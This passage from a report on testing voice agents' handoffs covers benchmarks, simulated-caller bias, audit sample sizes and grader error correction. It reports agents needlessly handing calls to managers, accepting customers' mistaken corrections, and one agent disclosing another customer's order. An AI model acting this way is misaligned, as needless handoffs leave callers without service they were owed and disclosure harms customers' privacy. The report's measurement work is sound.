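| *τ-Voice* | Simulated voice | Only if the request is beyond the agent's powers | Usually |
| τ-Entity | Simulated voice | No | Yes, because only the correct detail passes |
| Bogavelli and colleagues | Simulated voice | In scenarios that allow it | In some scenarios, the caller refuses the transfer |
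| Speech Agent Arena | Paid human callers | Yes | Yes |
| *PersonaChatBench* (2026) | Simulated text | Yes | Yes |
| *SCOPE* (2026) | Text | Yes | Yes |

The Speech Agent Arena, run by Artificial Analysis, comes closest to what a buyer of voice agents needs. In some of its tasks, the correct final action is to pass the problem to a supervisor, and the agent fails if it misdescribes the problem or the caller's request. An agent also fails if it transfers a caller whose order it should have placed. But the Arena has only 15 tasks that use tools, and it reports a single success rate, so a buyer can't see whether a model hands off too often or too rarely.

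*SCOPE* uses a simple handoff test based on two questions: whether the conversation called for a person, and whether the agent's last reply provided one. The agent is right only if the two answers match. Opening a ticket that a specialist will handle counts as a handoff, but reading out a phone number for the customer to call does not. Reporting the results as a single percentage can mislead, because if 16% of calls need a person, an agent that never hands off will still score 84%.

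Text tests show that agents sometimes hand off conversations needlessly. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) lists this as a separate type of failure, in which the agent could have completed or refused the request itself. In *PersonaChatBench*, agents handed off 3.8% of conversations with a neutral customer, but 31.2% with a type of customer who kept talking after the agent had given its decision. Graders marked 152 of those 179 handoffs as wrong. In one case, 17 of 20 models passed the customer to a manager when they should have answered the question and closed the case.

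The same benchmark includes a customer who doubts details they gave earlier. When the policy didn't require agents to check the record, they checked it and reported what it showed in only 26% of the scored conversations. In the rest, they accepted the customer's new version and moved on. Voice tests should therefore include some mistaken corrections, or developers may end up with agents that make correct orders wrong whenever a caller hesitates.

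### What simulated callers get wrong

Simulated callers make tests cheap and repeatable, but they can bias the results against handing off. *τ-Voice* acknowledges that its simulated caller is more patient than a real one and has a perfect memory. If an agent takes seven attempts to understand an email address, a real caller might hang up before the seventh, but the simulated caller stays on the line. The test then records a success, and a handoff after the second attempt would have looked needless.

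Some tests limit the caller's patience. In the test by Bogavelli and colleagues, callers hang up after five unhelpful turns in a row. A developer should try several limits, because an agent that does well with a limit of ten turns but badly with a limit of three depends on patient callers.

Simulated callers' mistakes distort test scores as well as training. The caller was at fault in 14 of the 91 failed *τ-Voice* calls. *CUEing User Simulators* describes a simulated customer who changed identity partway through a conversation. The agent accepted the new name and disclosed another customer's order, so both the simulated customer and the agent had failed. When a caller contradicts its instructions, Artificial Analysis now discards the call and reruns it up to three times.

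*MTVA-Bench* (2026) warns that the language model playing the caller may favour agents built on similar models. Two copies of a model may interpret each other's phrasing more accurately than a person's. Testing with caller models from several companies would reveal some of this bias.

### Auditing the calls an agent kept

A company that already uses an agent can test it on real calls. The simplest way is to use mystery callers, who know what they asked for and can recognise an error that the agent's log records as a success. The drive-thru studies used them for this reason. A pizzeria could give testers some orders the agent should complete and some it should hand off, to measure both missed and needless handoffs. But testers are expensive, and 120 calls would reveal only about five silent errors if 4% of calls contained one.

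A company can audit a large random sample of ordinary calls that the agent didn't hand off, including those in which the caller hung up. A listener plays each recording, writes down what the caller wanted, and then compares this with the order in the system. The listener shouldn't see the agent's transcript or the order before writing this down, because people tend to hear what they have just read.

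The audit must include enough calls for the pizzeria to tell whether the silent-error rate is, say, 2% or 4%. If the true rate is 4%, an audit of 100 calls will find two errors or fewer about 23% of the time, which would make the rate look like 2% or lower.

To compare two agents, or the same agent before and after an update, the pizzeria needs about this many calls for each:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

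The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 2% and 4%, this comes to 7.84 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 calls per agent. At five minutes a call, listening to all 2,280 would take 190 hours. Checking one agent against a fixed target of 2% would take about 480 calls, or 40 hours.

The pizzeria should also report the uncertainty in its result. Artificial Analysis uses the Wilson interval for its success rates, and the same formula suits rare errors. If *p* is the observed rate and *n* the number of calls, the 95% range is

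[*p* + 1.92/*n* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + 0.96/*n*²)] / (1 + 3.84/*n*)

Two errors in 100 calls give an estimated error rate of 0.6% to 7.0%. Ten errors in 500 calls give 1.1% to 3.6%, which is narrow enough to rule out an error rate of 4%.

Confidence scores can make an audit more precise without adding calls. Suppose 80% of kept calls have high scores and a silent-error rate of 1%, while the other 20% have lower scores and a rate of 16%. The overall rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 16% = 4%. If the pizzeria audits 250 calls from each group and weights the results by each group's share of kept calls, its margin of error is about 1.3 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for 500 calls drawn at random. Without the weights, it would overestimate the error rate at 8.5%.

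### When an AI grader does the listening

Language models can grade thousands of calls for less than the cost of 190 hours of listening. But many of these models are given only a transcript, which may contain the same error that misled the agent. The logs of the freight negotiations, for example, contain a complete question followed by a clear "ok", so a grader using them would pass a deal that the carrier never agreed to.

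The Arena's graders can miss related problems. They read the transcript and the tool calls, and they are instructed not to fail a model over the spelling of a name that the caller didn't spell out. This is fair to the model, since the transcript may be wrong, but it can let some misheard names pass. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) adds that long silences, interruptions and overlapping speech are hard to judge from text, although they can lead callers to repeat themselves or hang up.

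Even a fairly accurate grader can be useless for rare errors. If it wrongly flags 2% of correct calls, an agent with a true error rate of 2% will appear to have a rate of about 4%. A company can correct for this by having people listen to a sample of the same calls. If the grader misses a share *m* of real errors and wrongly flags a share *f* of correct calls, and it flags a share *g* overall, the true error rate is

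(*g* − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*)

Suppose the grader flags 5% of calls, misses a quarter of real errors and wrongly flags 2% of correct calls. The true error rate is then 0.03 / 0.73, or about 4.1%. But if the grader wrongly flags 3% of correct calls, the estimate falls to 2.8%, so the company has to measure the false alarm rate precisely. It may be better to have people listen to the calls the grader flags, along with a random sample of the calls it passed.

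### Repeat calls and unequal results

Counting repeat calls, as New York City's proposal would require companies to do, takes less work than an audit and can warn of errors. Comparing the agent's repeat-call rate with employees' is fair only for similar requests, because the agent usually keeps the easier ones. An audit can show how many errors the count misses. If it finds 20 callers with silent errors and only 8 of them called again, repeat calls catch roughly 40% of such errors, though with so small a sample the true share could be anywhere from about 22% to 61%.

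A random audit is usually too small to measure how well the agent serves a minority of callers. If 5% of callers have a speech impairment, an audit of 500 calls will include about 25 of them, too few to distinguish a silent-error rate of 4% from one of 15%. The company would do better to pay volunteers with different accents and impairments to make test calls than to guess from the sound of a voice who has a disability. *τ-Voice* uses synthetic voices for its accents and describes those results as indicative, not definitive.

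The company should report missed and needless handoffs separately for each group of callers. An agent that hands off every caller with a strong accent will make no silent errors in that group, but those callers will always have to wait for an employee.

### Testing thresholds on real calls

The most direct way to test a threshold is to assign different thresholds to calls at random and compare the results. Suppose the pizzeria tries thresholds of 75% and 85%. Out of 10,000 calls, perhaps 500 have scores between the two. The two thresholds treat only these calls differently, so the pizzeria should audit all 500 instead of comparing overall error rates, where the difference would be hard to see.

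If the agent keeps 250 of these orders and gets 20% wrong, the 50 errors cost $300. Handing off the other 250 costs $225, plus about $45 for employees' errors. The higher threshold looks $30 cheaper, but chance alone could shift the difference by about $80 either way. The pizzeria would need around seven months of similar data to be confident of the result, and a difference this small hardly matters. Comparing thresholds that are farther apart would give a clearer answer sooner.

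If the pizzeria assigns thresholds call by call, every extra handoff lengthens the queue for callers in both groups. It can avoid most of this problem by picking each day's threshold at random, but it would then need more calls, because a rainy Friday differs from a quiet Monday in other ways too. The rules that override the confidence score should stay in force under either threshold.
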